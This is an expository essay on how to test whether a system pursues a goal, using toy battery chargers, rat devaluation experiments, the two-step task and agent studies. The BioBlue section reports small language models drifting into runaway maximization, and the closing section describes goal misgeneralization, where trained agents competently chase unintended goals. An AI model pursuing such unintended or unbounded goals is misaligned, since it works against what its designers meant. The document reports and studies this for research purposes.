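Suppose a tester connects a lamp that drains an extra 2 points per step from the battery for 20 steps. If a charger doesn't compensate, its battery should end up 2 × 20 = 40 points lower than it would have without the lamp. While the lamp is on, waiting takes the charge from c to c − 3 and recharging takes it to c + 2. The planning charger's model doesn't include the lamp, so it still predicts c − 1 and c + 4.

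| Charge after step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning charger | 50 | 47 | 49 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Table charger | 50 | 47 | 49 | 51 | 48 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Timed charger | 50 | 47 | 44 | 46 | 43 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The timed charger loses exactly the calculated 40 points of charge, and its charge stays near 10 after the tester removes the lamp. Its charge had been steady only because its clock happened to match the normal drain. The disturbance therefore distinguishes the timed charger from the planning charger, which was identical to it in the undisturbed record.

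The other two chargers never move more than 4 points from 50. Each recharges 12 times in the 20 steps, instead of the 4 times it would have without the lamp. The 8 extra recharges add 5 points each, 40 in total. Any charger that ended the 20 steps at 50 would have needed the same 8 extra recharges, however it worked, as the behavioural illusion predicts. The table charger stays slightly closer to 50, averaging 49 against the planning charger's 48, because the planning charger's model leaves out the lamp and so predicts the wrong level. If an engineer added the lamp to that model, the planning charger would stay between 48 and 52.

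The test can therefore distinguish regulation from coincidence, but it cannot distinguish a planner from a table. According to some theorems, a good regulator must in some sense contain a model of what it regulates. Even if the table charger contains such a model, the charger does not use it to predict anything.

An agent can also fail this test while still trying to regulate its charge. If the lamp drained 5 points per step, both regulating chargers would lose a net point per step even if they recharged constantly. The tester would have to look at their actions as well as the charge.

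A pass doesn't show which variable the charger regulates. The planning charger with the faulty sensor, for instance, regulates the reading, not the true charge. A tester could find this out by shifting the reading without touching the battery, because the charger would change the true charge to bring the reading back. In a human version by Powers and colleagues, people move a mouse so that a white dot traces a rectangle on the screen, and they don't notice that their hands are moving in a near-perfect circle.

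### Agents that learn to regulate

An engineer wrote the chargers' rules or set up their training around a particular charge level. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning* is a general way of training agents to keep internal quantities steady. The neuroscientists Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set it out in papers from 2011 and 2014. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) reviews the theory and the work that followed from it.

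The theory starts from the agent's *drive*, the distance of its internal state from the set point:

d(H) = (Σ |hᵢ* − hᵢ|ᵐ)^(1/n)

where hᵢ is the level of the i-th internal variable, hᵢ* is its set point, and m and n shape the curve. If both are 2, the drive is the ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for a step is the amount by which it reduces the drive. For a battery with a set point of 50, recharging at 40 takes the charge to 44 and the drive from 10 to 6, a reward of 4. Recharging at 49 takes the charge to 53 and the drive from 1 to 3, a reward of −2. The same action is good or bad depending on the agent's need.

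An agent that maximizes this reward also minimizes its deviation from the set point. Let d₀, d₁, d₂, … be the drive at successive steps. The discounted total reward is

(d₀ − d₁) + γ(d₁ − d₂) + γ²(d₂ − d₃) + … = d₀ − (1 − γ)(d₁ + γd₂ + γ²d₃ + …)

The agent can't change its starting drive d₀, so it can increase the total only by reducing the last bracket, the discounted sum of future deviations. This result holds only with discounting, because if γ were 1, everything between the first and last steps would cancel, and a slow return to the set point would earn as much as a fast one.

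Some of the resulting behaviour resembles that of animals. With a suitable drive function, agents avoid risk and find food more rewarding the hungrier they are. One need can also reduce the reward for meeting another. If the drive function is straight-line distance, a drink that brings an agent from 4 units short of water to 3 earns a reward of 1 if it isn't hungry, but only about 0.76 if it is also 3 units short of food.

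Agents trained this way may let a deviation grow for a while if that reduces the total deviation later. Yoshida and colleagues compare this to a fever, in which the body temporarily gives up its normal temperature to fight an infection. A tester who looked only at the first few steps after a disturbance might wrongly conclude that such an agent wasn't regulating anything.

The agents can also act before a disturbance arrives. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, a bell rang before each exposure to cold. At first the simulated animal's temperature kept falling below its set point. With practice the animal learned to shiver at the bell, which warmed it in advance by about the right amount. Most early studies of this kind used model-free agents, so anticipation is weak evidence of a planner if the agent has practised with the same warning. A planner with the disturbance in its model could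 prepare for it the first time.

Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues trained neural networks on a harder version of the problem in *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024). An agent in a square enclosure had to keep its levels of two resources near set points of 1 and 2 by walking to two places where it could consume them. Both levels fell even when the agent did nothing, and fatigue could force it to rest or sleep. At first the agent wandered and its levels fell below zero. After about 3,000 iterations neither level dropped below 1 again, and in longer runs both stayed close to their set points.

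Laurencon and colleagues' agent is model-based. It chooses actions by combining the outputs of two networks, one that predicts how its state will change and one that estimates future deviations. It clearly learned to make up for ordinary depletion. About 30% of its actions were exploratory, so it also had to cope with its own random detours, but it met those throughout training. The researchers did not add a new disturbance after training, so their results don't show whether the agent would cope with, for example, one resource draining twice as fast.

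Disturbing the regulated quantity is a proper test only if the agent has stopped learning first. An agent that is still learning may recover from a new disturbance by acquiring a new policy, and its recovery is then little evidence of the old policy's goal.

### Language models asked to keep a level steady

A language model can receive its set point in words instead of through training. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, gave two models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the job of keeping a number near a stated target. At each step the model chose how much to add, which could be nothing, and the number then changed by a random whole amount between −5 and +3:

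Hₜ₊₁ = Hₜ + aₜ + Δₜ

The random changes averaged −1, so if the model never added anything, the number would fall by about 100 over a 100-step run. A model that overshot could only stop adding and wait for the number to fall. It earned a point for each unit it added, but when the number was more than 10 units from the target, it lost 10 points for every unit of that distance. At 11 above the target, the penalty was 110 points, far more than the model could gain by adding a few units.

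The models saw the rules, all their past actions and rewards, and the current state. In a second version, they had to keep two independent numbers steady. Two other tasks were harvesting a renewable resource and balancing two growing totals. Each model did each task ten times.

Across the four tasks, some runs went well throughout, but in many others the models behaved sensibly for tens of steps and then went wrong. The failures followed patterns. A model might repeat a sequence of actions that the situation didn't call for, attend to one objective and neglect the other, or keep increasing a quantity, sometimes by growing amounts. The models could easily leave a single number unchanged when that was best, but they often failed to do so when there were two, even though neither number affected the other.

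Pihlakas and Kuriakose stress how much these failures look like those of an agent that maximizes one thing without limit. They also consider that the models may have been imitating their own earlier outputs, which could produce the repeated patterns and perhaps the runaway growth. One could test this by leaving out the history, since the current state was enough to choose a good action. If the failures went away, imitation would be the more likely cause.

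The researchers identified the failure patterns by reading the logs, and both models are small ones from 2024, so we can't tell from the results how often current systems would fail. But the results show that passing a short disturbance test is not enough. A model's behaviour might fit the goal of staying near the target for the first few dozen steps, and after that the goal of adding as much as possible. Someone who thinks goals are patterns in behaviour would have to say either that the goal changed or that the model never quite had the first one.

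### Optimizing systems

In the essay *The ground of optimization*, the alignment researcher Alex Flint uses recovery from disturbance to define an *optimizing system*. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states, its *basin of attraction*, towards a much smaller set of target states, despite disturbances along the way.

One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of two by repeatedly improving an estimate. If someone overwrites the estimate partway through, the next steps correct it and the answer comes out the same. Most programs would give a wrong answer or crash. A building crew is an optimizing system in the same sense, because if someone removes a wall overnight, the crew puts it back. A satellite is not, because it stays in its new orbit after a push. A bottle cap is not one either, because a water molecule outside the bottle has no tendency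 to go back in.

By this definition, a battery with the planning charger or the table charger is an optimizing system. A battery with the timed charger is more like the satellite, because it continues at a lower charge level after the lamp drains it.

Flint defines optimization as something the whole system does, not the agent. One can identify a part that does the optimizing when a robot moves a vase, but not when a tree grows. A person trying to make money would fail without a liver, but that doesn't mean the liver is trying to make money. Flint thinks the question of which part is "the optimizer" often has no answer, in which case it would be a mistake to ask whether the table charger's goal is in the table.

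A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley also qualifies, though only weakly. A barrier would stop it, whereas a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom could lift it over. Flint also compares systems by how easily a tiny change gives them a new target. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the ball to the top of the hill, but no tiny change would send the ball there without the robot. This comparison distinguishes the planning charger from the table charger, because the planning charger is easier to retarget. But retargeting involves altering the charger, so a tester who only disturbs the battery won't discover this difference.

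Critics of the definition point out that some optimizers don't work step by step, such as a program that finds the minimum of a function by solving an equation, so it is not obvious what recovering along the way would mean for them. It is also unclear how to measure whether the target set is "small". *Defining optimization*, a statement of research problems in the theory of agents, says that no formal definition of an optimizing system is generally accepted.

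### When "would have recovered" goes wrong

Philosophers had tried something similar decades earlier. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) traces the *cybernetic* theory of goals to work in the 1940s on machines such as thermostats and guided missiles. On this theory, a system is directed at an outcome if its behaviour is *plastic*, meaning it reaches the outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and *persistent*, meaning it adjusts to disturbances that would otherwise prevent the outcome. A falcon hunting in a field is both plastic and persistent. The theory is meant to explain goals entirely in terms of causes and effects, without mentioning intentions.

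The trouble starts with goals that a system never reaches. A cat crouches at a mousehole and no mouse comes out. Nothing that happens shows that it was after a mouse and not a bird. The obvious repair is to say that the cat *would* have caught a mouse if one had appeared, adapting its movements as necessary. Tugby argues that such definitions run into the same counterexamples as attempts to define fragility as "would break if struck":

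- The goal may disappear when the test begins. Suppose that as the mouse appears, the cat's owner puts down some salmon and the cat loses interest in the mouse. It was still waiting for a mouse until then.
- Something outside the system may block the outcome. A bird of prey may be trying to kill, but strange shadows cast by its prey confuse it and it misses.
- The outcome may occur without being the goal. The cat would also go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, but that doesn't mean it was crouching there for cream.

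All three could happen with a battery. A safety switch might disconnect the planning charger as soon as the tester plugs in the lamp. A broken cable might stop the current even though the charger keeps trying to recharge the battery. An attendant might top up the timed charger's battery whenever it runs low, so that the charge recovers without any action by the charger.

Requiring the system's relevant inner properties to stay the same throughout deals with the first kind of case but not the other two. Adding "as long as there are no obstacles" doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can list every possible obstacle. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, the definition requires only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it, which is true of everything.

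A more promising reply, which Tugby mentions in a note, is to require the outcome in a suitable proportion of cases instead of all of them. Critics object that this too may become trivial, but it is close to what a careful tester already does. The counterexamples are also less damaging to the test than to the definition, because a tester who finds the safety switch, the broken cable or the attendant can remove it and run the test again without listing every possible obstacle in advance.

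Tugby prefers to explain what a system would do by its goal-directedness, rather than the reverse. On this view, goal-directedness is a real property of the system, a kind of *power*. A power can exist without ever producing its effect, so the cat can have its goal even if no mouse appears. Tugby admits that impossible goals may still be a problem. The proposal changes little for a tester, because what a system does under disturbance is still the main evidence that it has the power.

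In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher Samir Okasha (2022) argues that no behavioural version of the theory has managed to exclude a marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl, pick out a single goal and allow for failure. He thinks that if goal-directed processes have anything objective in common, it is probably an inner state that represents the goal and helps to cause the behaviour. Otherwise, people may be projecting goals onto processes that remind them of their own behaviour. Tugby doubts that simple systems such as thermostats literally represent anything, so requiring an inner representation may exclude the machines that inspired the theory.

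Okasha also describes *Portia* spiders, whose detours around obstacles are easy to mistake for planning. The spiders seem to study the ground before setting off, and they detour to reach their prey even when this takes it out of sight. Experiments have shown that the spider chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about the horizontal lines in its field of view, without planning a route. The rule leads it to the prey by the most direct way.

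## Changing what an outcome is worth

Draining the battery did not distinguish the planning charger from the table charger, because both brought the charge back to 50. A tester can instead leave the battery alone and change whether 50 is worth reaching. Psychologists similarly change what an outcome is worth to an animal to tell goal-directed actions from habits. An action is goal-directed if the animal performs it because it expects a particular outcome and currently wants that outcome, whereas the situation alone triggers a habit. For example, someone driving to the beach on a Saturday may take the road to the office out of habit.

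### Spoiling a reward

The standard test is *outcome devaluation*. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran an early version on hungry rats:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type of food, which arrived whether or not they pressed.
2. The experimenters taught one group of rats to dislike the food they had worked for, and the other group to dislike the free food.
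3. The rats then had access to the lever again, but it no longer produced anything. The experimenters counted how often they pressed it.

The rats learned to dislike either the food they earned by pressing a lever or the food they got free, because an injection made them ill after they ate it. Those that disliked the lever's food pressed less than those that disliked the free food. Both groups had learned an aversion, so a general loss of appetite can't explain the difference, and later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. If rewards only strengthened the habit of pressing, teaching the rats to dislike the food separately from pressing would not have changed how much they pressed.

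The lever has to produce nothing in the last stage because a disliked pellet would punish the press that delivered it. Even a rat that pressed purely from habit would then learn during the test to press less. *Stimulus control of habits* reports this effect. Rats with an aversion to their sugar pellets pressed as much as rats without one in the unrewarded test, but the rats with the aversion pressed less once pressing produced pellets again. A tester who ran only the rewarded test would have mistaken their habit for a goal-directed action.

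Animals also press less when pressing no longer produces food, so the test needs a comparison. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a version in which each animal learns to press two levers for pellets of two different flavours. The absence of pellets reduces pressing on both levers equally, whereas spoiling one flavour should reduce pressing only on the lever that produced it.

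A rat that keeps pressing the lever may not have learned to dislike the food, so experimenters check this separately. In *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure*, rats whose food had been devalued pressed the lever as often as the others but went to the food tray less often, so the devaluation had evidently worked. The food's new value affected the rats' tray visits but not their lever pressing in the same session.

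Long training can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes this effect as repeatedly replicated in animals and humans. However, Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, cite five failed attempts by Sanne de Wit and colleagues to create habits in healthy people by overtraining.

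Whether a habit forms depends on more than the amount of practice. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) reports that about 360 rewarded presses can create a habit in rats that are free to press throughout long sessions. But when presses counted only during a 30-second tone, and only half of the tones brought a reward, rats were still goal-directed after about 1,054. When every tone brought a reward, a habit formed, perhaps because the rats stopped paying attention to such a predictable reward. Habits are also reversible, since an unexpected reward or a change of surroundings can make the rats sensitive to the food's value again. A failed devaluation test therefore doesn't show that the animal has permanently lost the goal.

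### Belief and desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed a standard for attributing intentions to animals. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, summarizes it as two criteria for a goal-directed action. The agent must show that it knows how the action relates to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion).

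Devaluation changes the animal's desire for the food. To test its belief that the action produces the food, experimenters use *contingency degradation*, which leaves the food as attractive as before but makes the action pointless. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a typical procedure, in which an animal learns to press a lever for pellets and the pellets then start to arrive independently of pressing. If a press has a one-in-twenty chance of bringing a pellet, and a pellet becomes just as likely when the rat does nothing, pressing gains the rat nothing. Rats in such experiments do press less.

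*Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes a pigeon whose pecking looked purposeful but failed the belief criterion. The pigeon pecked at a small visual signal that had always come before food. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pecking died away. Once the pigeon had stopped pecking, food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

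The critics Allen and Bekoff had suggested that an animal in this position might reasonably keep believing that its approach works, since it still gets food some of the time. The cycle is hard to reconcile with their suggestion, because the pigeon went back to pecking after *not* pecking had brought it food.

Heyes and Dickinson also warn that an animal can fail these tests even if it does act on beliefs and desires. For example, thirst changes how hard a hungry rat works for sugar water only if the rat has previously tasted sugar water while thirsty. Until then, it has had no chance to learn what sugar water is worth to it in that state.

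Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, found something similar with illness. Thirsty rats had to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, to get sugar water. After one session with sugar water, half of the rats received the injection that made them ill immediately and the others six hours later, too late to connect it with the drink. The next day, the rats injected immediately performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as often. In another experiment, all the rats received the injection immediately, and some tasted the sugar water again before the test. Those rats also performed the first action less. The illness directly affected the action closest to the drink, but the earlier action changed only after the rats had discovered that they no longer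 liked the drink.

The same could happen with an artificial planner. If it stores a number for how good an outcome is, and the tester's intervention doesn't change that number, the planner will keep working for the outcome and seem to be following a habit.

### New instructions for the chargers

Suppose the tester replaces the planning charger's stored set point of 50 with 30. Starting from a charge of 50, it waits 22 steps until the charge is 28, recharges to 32, and then stays between 28 and 32. The table charger has no stored set point to replace, so it stays between 49 and 53, and would do so even if holding that level were now ruining the battery.

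This difference depends partly on what each charger can receive as input. An engineer could train a larger table with an entry for each of the 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations of charge and set point. Given a set point of 30, it would hold the battery near 30 without predicting anything. Devaluation is therefore good evidence of planning only if training did not cover the change in worth. The larger table is also awkward for the view that goals belong to the process that selects actions, because it uses a representation of the target to choose, as a guided missile can, but does not search.

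Next, the tester swaps the effects of the two buttons, so that pressing "recharge" lowers the charge by 1 and pressing "wait" raises it by 4. Once its model contains the new rules, the planning charger presses the other button at each level, and the charge follows the same course as before. The table charger still presses the same button at each level, which is now the wrong one. If the charge is below 50 at the time of the swap, it keeps pressing "recharge" until the battery is flat, and if the charge is 50 or more, it keeps pressing "wait" until the battery is full.

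The planning charger makes the same kind of mistake if nobody updates its model. A failure after the swap may therefore mean that the agent has no planner, or that its planner uses an outdated model.

Rats need time to discover that their levers have changed, and in that time they could also form new habits. *Long-term effects of THC exposure on reward learning and motivated behavior* describes a way to tell the two apart. The experimenters swapped the foods produced by two levers, trained the rats for five days, and then devalued one food. A rat that has learned the new arrangement should avoid the lever that now produces that food, while a rat that has only formed new habits would have no reason to prefer either lever.

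### When a full stomach is the wrong test

Experimenters often devalue a food by letting the rat eat as much of it as it wants. This method can be misleading when the agent senses its own needs. If someone charges the battery to 90, the table charger waits 41 steps, until the charge falls to 49, before it recharges. It is only following the table's entries for high charges, but it seems to have lost interest in an outcome it has plenty of. A model-free agent that senses hunger can likewise learn one value for pressing when hungry and another for pressing when full.

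Contingency degradation has the same weakness. Suppose a solar panel supplies 1 point per step, which exactly replaces the normal drain. The table charger waits when its charge is 50, so the charge stays at 50 and the agent never recharges again. It has no information about what recharging does, but it might seem to have noticed that recharging had become unnecessary.

The problem also arises with rats. Balleine and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which rats performed two actions in sequence for food pellets. Feeding the rats their ordinary food until they were full reduced the second action but not the first. The first action declined only in rats that had eaten the pellets while full.

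One improvement is to feed the rat one of two foods until it is full and see whether it then avoids only the lever that produces that food, as in *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations*. The rat's general hunger is then the same for both levers. But an agent might sense which food it has had too much of and have learned what to do in that state. Creating a need the agent has never had is safer.

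In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge changed what salt was worth to rats. Whenever one lever appeared, the rats received a squirt of extremely salty water in the mouth, while another lever was followed by sugar water. The rats learned to avoid the salt lever. The researchers then used drugs to make them crave salt for the first time. When the salt lever next appeared, the rats approached and nibbled it about as eagerly as the sugar lever, although they had not yet tasted the salt while craving it. A value stored from experience would still have been negative, so the rats must have combined what the lever predicted with what they now needed.

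The rats' quick response is good evidence of a desire that changes without relearning, but not of a belief about an action, because the lever only signalled the salt, which arrived whatever the rats did. Rats also have an inborn appetite for salt when they lack it, so they might not respond as quickly to every new need.

### The two-step task and its mimics

Behind Shimi's question is the textbook idea that goal-directed action is model-based and habit is model-free. Much of the support for this idea comes from devaluation. A model-based agent predicts that pressing will produce a pellet and considers what a pellet is worth, so spoiling the pellets affects its choice at once. A model-free agent has stored a value for pressing, and that value stays high until the agent presses and gets a bad result.

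A devaluation test usually changes a reward once and compares behaviour before and after. Nathaniel Daw and colleagues designed the *two-step task*, published in 2011, to detect planning in a long series of choices. A participant first chooses between A and B. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* explains that A leads to second stage a 70% of the time and to second stage b 30% of the time, while B has the opposite odds. The participant then makes another choice, which brings a reward with a probability that drifts slowly between 25% and 75%.

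Suppose someone chooses A, arrives at b by a rare transition, and wins. A simple model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A, because a reward followed it. A planner instead raises its estimate for b and favours B, which leads to b more often. If its estimate for b rises from 0.5 to 0.6 and its estimate for a stays at 0.5, then A is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53 and B is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57. So if a reward after a rare transition makes people *less* likely to repeat their first choice, that is the sign of planning.

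*Devaluation and sequential decisions* tested the same people on both kinds of task. As a group, they chose the devalued option less and showed the sign of planning, which fits the textbook idea. But *No substantial change in the balance between model-free and model-based control* found that training on the two-step task did not noticeably shift people towards the model-free pattern. This is surprising if model-free control is the same as habit, because practice is supposed to produce habits.

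Akam and colleagues used simulations to show that an agent can produce the sign of planning without planning. They first found that planning barely helps in the original task, where their planner won on 55.7% of trials, their simple model-free learner on 55.8%, and random choice on 50%. They therefore simplified the task by removing the second choice and raising the frequency of the common transitions to 80%. One second stage now gave a reward 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities swapped from time to time. The planner then won on 64.9% of trials and the simple learner on 59.4%.

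Even the simple learner now seemed to plan. An agent that already favours the better option is more likely both to get a reward after a common transition and to repeat its choice, so the two are correlated even when the agent doesn't plan. Akam and colleagues confirmed that adding a term to the statistical analysis, as earlier work had suggested, removes this effect.

The "reward-as-cue" agent is harder to detect. It treats the result of one trial as a signal for the next, and uses model-free learning to find the best response to each signal. It learns a table of only four entries, shown in the last column below.

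| After choosing A | Simple learner tends to choose | Planner tends to choose | Reward-as-cue agent chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition to a, reward | A | A | A |
| Common transition to a, no reward | B | B | B |
| Rare transition to b, reward | A | B | B |
| Rare transition to b, no reward | B | A | A |

The last two columns are the same, and the extra statistical term doesn't help to tell this agent from the planner. A longer record does help, because the planner's choices depend on many earlier trials, while this agent's choices depend only on the last one.

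Even that difference disappears with the "latent-state" agent, which uses the whole history to estimate which stage, a or b, currently gives more reward. It chooses A if the better stage is probably a, and B if it is probably b. It never works out where A or B leads, yet it won about as often as the planner and behaved much like it in both analyses. Akam and colleagues could tell the two apart only by fitting detailed models of each strategy to the choices. This method works when the right strategy is among the candidates, which is easier to ensure in a simulation than with a rat or a trained network.

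In 2018 Jane Wang and colleagues reported that a recurrent network, one whose activity carries over from one step to the next, showed the sign of planning after model-free training. They had fixed its weights before the test, so it adapted from trial to trial only through its activity. The result is another reason not to infer how an agent works from how it was trained. But the sign can't distinguish planning from something like the latent-state strategy. Researchers have since found planning inside some recurrent networks by examining their activity.

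The habit half of the textbook idea also faces objections. Schulz and Scheuber mention an account in which habits form because recently repeated actions become stronger. Such habits would not depend on stored values, so they would not be model-free learning in the usual sense. *Navigation through the complex world* (Mugan, Amemiya and colleagues, 2023) describes agents that group actions into chains, plan only which chain to start, and then carry it out automatically. A tester could find either a habit or a plan in such an agent, depending on which action the test interrupts.

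### Predictions stored in advance

Some agents pass devaluation tests without running a model when they choose. They use a *successor representation*, which Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive representations*, define as the expected number of future visits to each state, with later visits counting for less:

M(s, s′) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ₊₁ = s′) ]

Here s is the current state, s′ is a possible future state, γ is the discount factor, and 1(…) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at that time and 0 otherwise. The agent learns the values M(s, s′) from experience and stores the reward for each state separately. The value of s is the sum of M(s, s′) × R(s′) over all states s′.

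For example, an agent has two levers, and each opens onto a corridor that leads to food, with pellets on the left and sugar water on the right. With γ = 0.9, the stored prediction for each lever's food is 0.9, because the food arrives one step after the corridor. If pellets are worth 10 and sugar water 6, the left lever has a value of 9 and the right one 5.4. If the pellets become worthless, the left lever's value falls to 0 as soon as the agent multiplies its prediction by the new worth, and the agent switches to the right. If someone instead swaps the foods, the agent still predicts pellets on the left and keeps pressing that lever until it relearns its predictions. As Mugan and colleagues explain, agents of this kind adjust quickly when rewards change but slowly when the consequences of actions change.

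The battery shows a further limitation. Suppose a charger learned such predictions for every charge level and both actions while making the same choices as the planning charger. Its reward then changes to −|c − 30|, where c is the charge. With γ = 0.9 and no further learning, it lets the charge fall past 30 and then holds it between 18 and 22. It still predicts that it will go back to holding 50 after the present choice. At 30 it therefore predicts a climb away from the new target after either action, and it waits because waiting delays the climb.

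This charger compares the predicted consequences of its actions, but it looks the predictions up instead of working them out, so whether it is a planner depends on how strictly one defines "predicting". Either way, a tester should change both the rewards and the effects of the actions, because passing the reward test alone doesn't show that an agent can work out the consequences of its actions afresh.

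### Devaluation in language-model agents

Schulz and Scheuber mention an earlier experiment in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a choice task presented as text. Much simpler strategies can mimic planning in the two-step task, so such signs are weak evidence about how a language model chooses.

*Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) includes a related test of how long people and language models stick with a goal when they can switch to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in only 10 of 40 runs, and only once in each of those. People completed an average of 38.6 goals, Gemini 2.5 Pro 39.0 and GPT-5 36.7. This is not a devaluation test, because the original goal is still worth something. Finishing it may be sensible, even though sticking with it when a better one is available could look like a habit.

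In November 2026 Schulz and Scheuber proposed a proper devaluation test as a way to study compulsive behaviour. Experimenters would train two identical copies of an agent, one briefly and one at length, to earn rewards by responding to cues. They would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that it no longer has value, and test both copies without feedback. They would also test whether the agent still knows which response earns which outcome, and whether disabling the pathway from cue to response makes it sensitive to the outcome's value again.

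An agent may keep working for an outcome that has become worthless. The cause is an overly strong habit if the agent does this only after long training, knows what its responses earn, and stops when the habit pathway is disabled. The cause is weak goal-directed control if the agent does this even after short training, has poor knowledge of what its responses earn, and continues when the habit pathway is disabled. In Heyes and Dickinson's terms, the second agent's belief about what its responses earn is too poor for its desire to guide them.

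Unlike rats, language models are pretrained on writing about habits and devaluation, so a model might produce the textbook pattern because it fits the text. Schulz and Scheuber suggest giving a written account of the experiment's training to a copy that didn't undergo it, to see whether the copy behaves the same way. Disabling a pathway avoids the problem because the text stays the same, but it requires a network with separate pathways for habit and goal-directed control, which current networks rarely have. Schulz and Scheuber had not run the experiment when they published the design.

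An agent with separate parts does exist, because its designers built it that way. Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, gave a language-model agent a memory of habits and a planner that imagines the results of its actions. The agent picks the action with the highest score

U = w·Q + (1 − w)·H

where Q is the planner's rating of the action, H is the strength of the habit, and w is the weight on planning, all between 0 and 1. The weight falls when the simulated person is under stress.

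Suppose the agent's habit of making coffee has a strength of 0.8, and coffee becomes worthless, so the planner rates it at Q = 0. The planner rates tea at 0.9, and the agent has no habit of making it. If the planner's weight w is 0.4, coffee scores 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 and tea scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the agent makes coffee and fails the devaluation test. If w is 0.6, coffee scores 0.32 and tea scores 0.54, so the agent makes tea. The planner rates both drinks correctly in both cases, so failing the test doesn't show that an agent has no planner.

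## Testing the goal in unfamiliar environments

Devaluation changes what an outcome is worth. A tester can also leave its worth alone and move the agent somewhere new, where two goals that used to call for the same actions no longer do. The earlier example of mazes in which every door is red shows the design:

1. Find two goals that training rewarded alike, such as reaching doors and reaching red things.
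2. Build environments where they come apart, such as a maze with a blue door and a red object.
3. Stop the training, run the agent there, and see which goal it pursues and how competently.

This test also applies to the table charger. A charge of 50 units fills half of a battery with a capacity of 100, but only a quarter of one with a capacity of 200. When moved to the larger battery, the charger holds the charge near 50 units if its sensor reports units, or near 100 units if its sensor reports a percentage. Either way, it steers competently towards a definite level in an unfamiliar battery by looking up entries in a table.

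### What counts as goal misgeneralization

Alignment researchers call one result of such a test *goal misgeneralization*. The agent competently pursues a goal in the new environment, but not the one its designers meant to instil. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations and a formal definition. It builds on the calculation by Orseau and colleagues that weighs agents against devices. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and, on average over the paths τ that it takes there,

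p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)

p_agt(τ) and p_dev(τ) are the probabilities of the path τ, averaged over candidate agents and candidate devices respectively. The test requires the agent to fail by the designers' standard while still acting as if it were pursuing a goal. The behavioural objective is then probably the candidate goal that best predicts the path, allowing for how likely each goal was beforehand.

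To check the definition, the researchers wrote four kinds of path through a 20-by-20 grid. As before, a lower score means a better explanation.

| Path | Agent score | Device score | Probability of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest route to the goal, which is where it always was | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Shortest route to the old position after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Random steps, unless the path meets one memorized route | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
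| Shortest route to the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

Only the second path is goal misgeneralization. The third is a failure of ability, and the calculation classifies it as a device. The calculation becomes intractable for anything much larger than a small grid, so the researchers inferred the agents' goals in their video-game experiments by watching them.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, set three conditions that don't depend on reinforcement learning:

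- The system behaves well in training and badly in the new setting.
- It visibly keeps its capabilities there.
- There is some non-trivial task at which it does nearly as well as possible, so an observer can attribute that goal to it.

Their formal definition adds that the system must be capable of the *intended* goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra training or a better prompt would make it do well. The definition is inspired by Dennett's intentional stance and does not require the system to represent a goal internally. Someone who thinks goals belong to the process that selects actions could therefore accept the results of every experiment that follows and still deny that the agents had goals.

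### Coins, cheese and keys

Langosco and colleagues used a model-free method to train agents on Procgen, a set of simple video games that generate new levels automatically. Each agent was a neural network that chose its move from the current screen and had no memory of earlier screens.

In CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Adding randomly placed coins to just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the result.

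Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and training method. Their agent earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so it was probably collecting coins only when it happened to run into them. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level went for the coin wherever it was placed.

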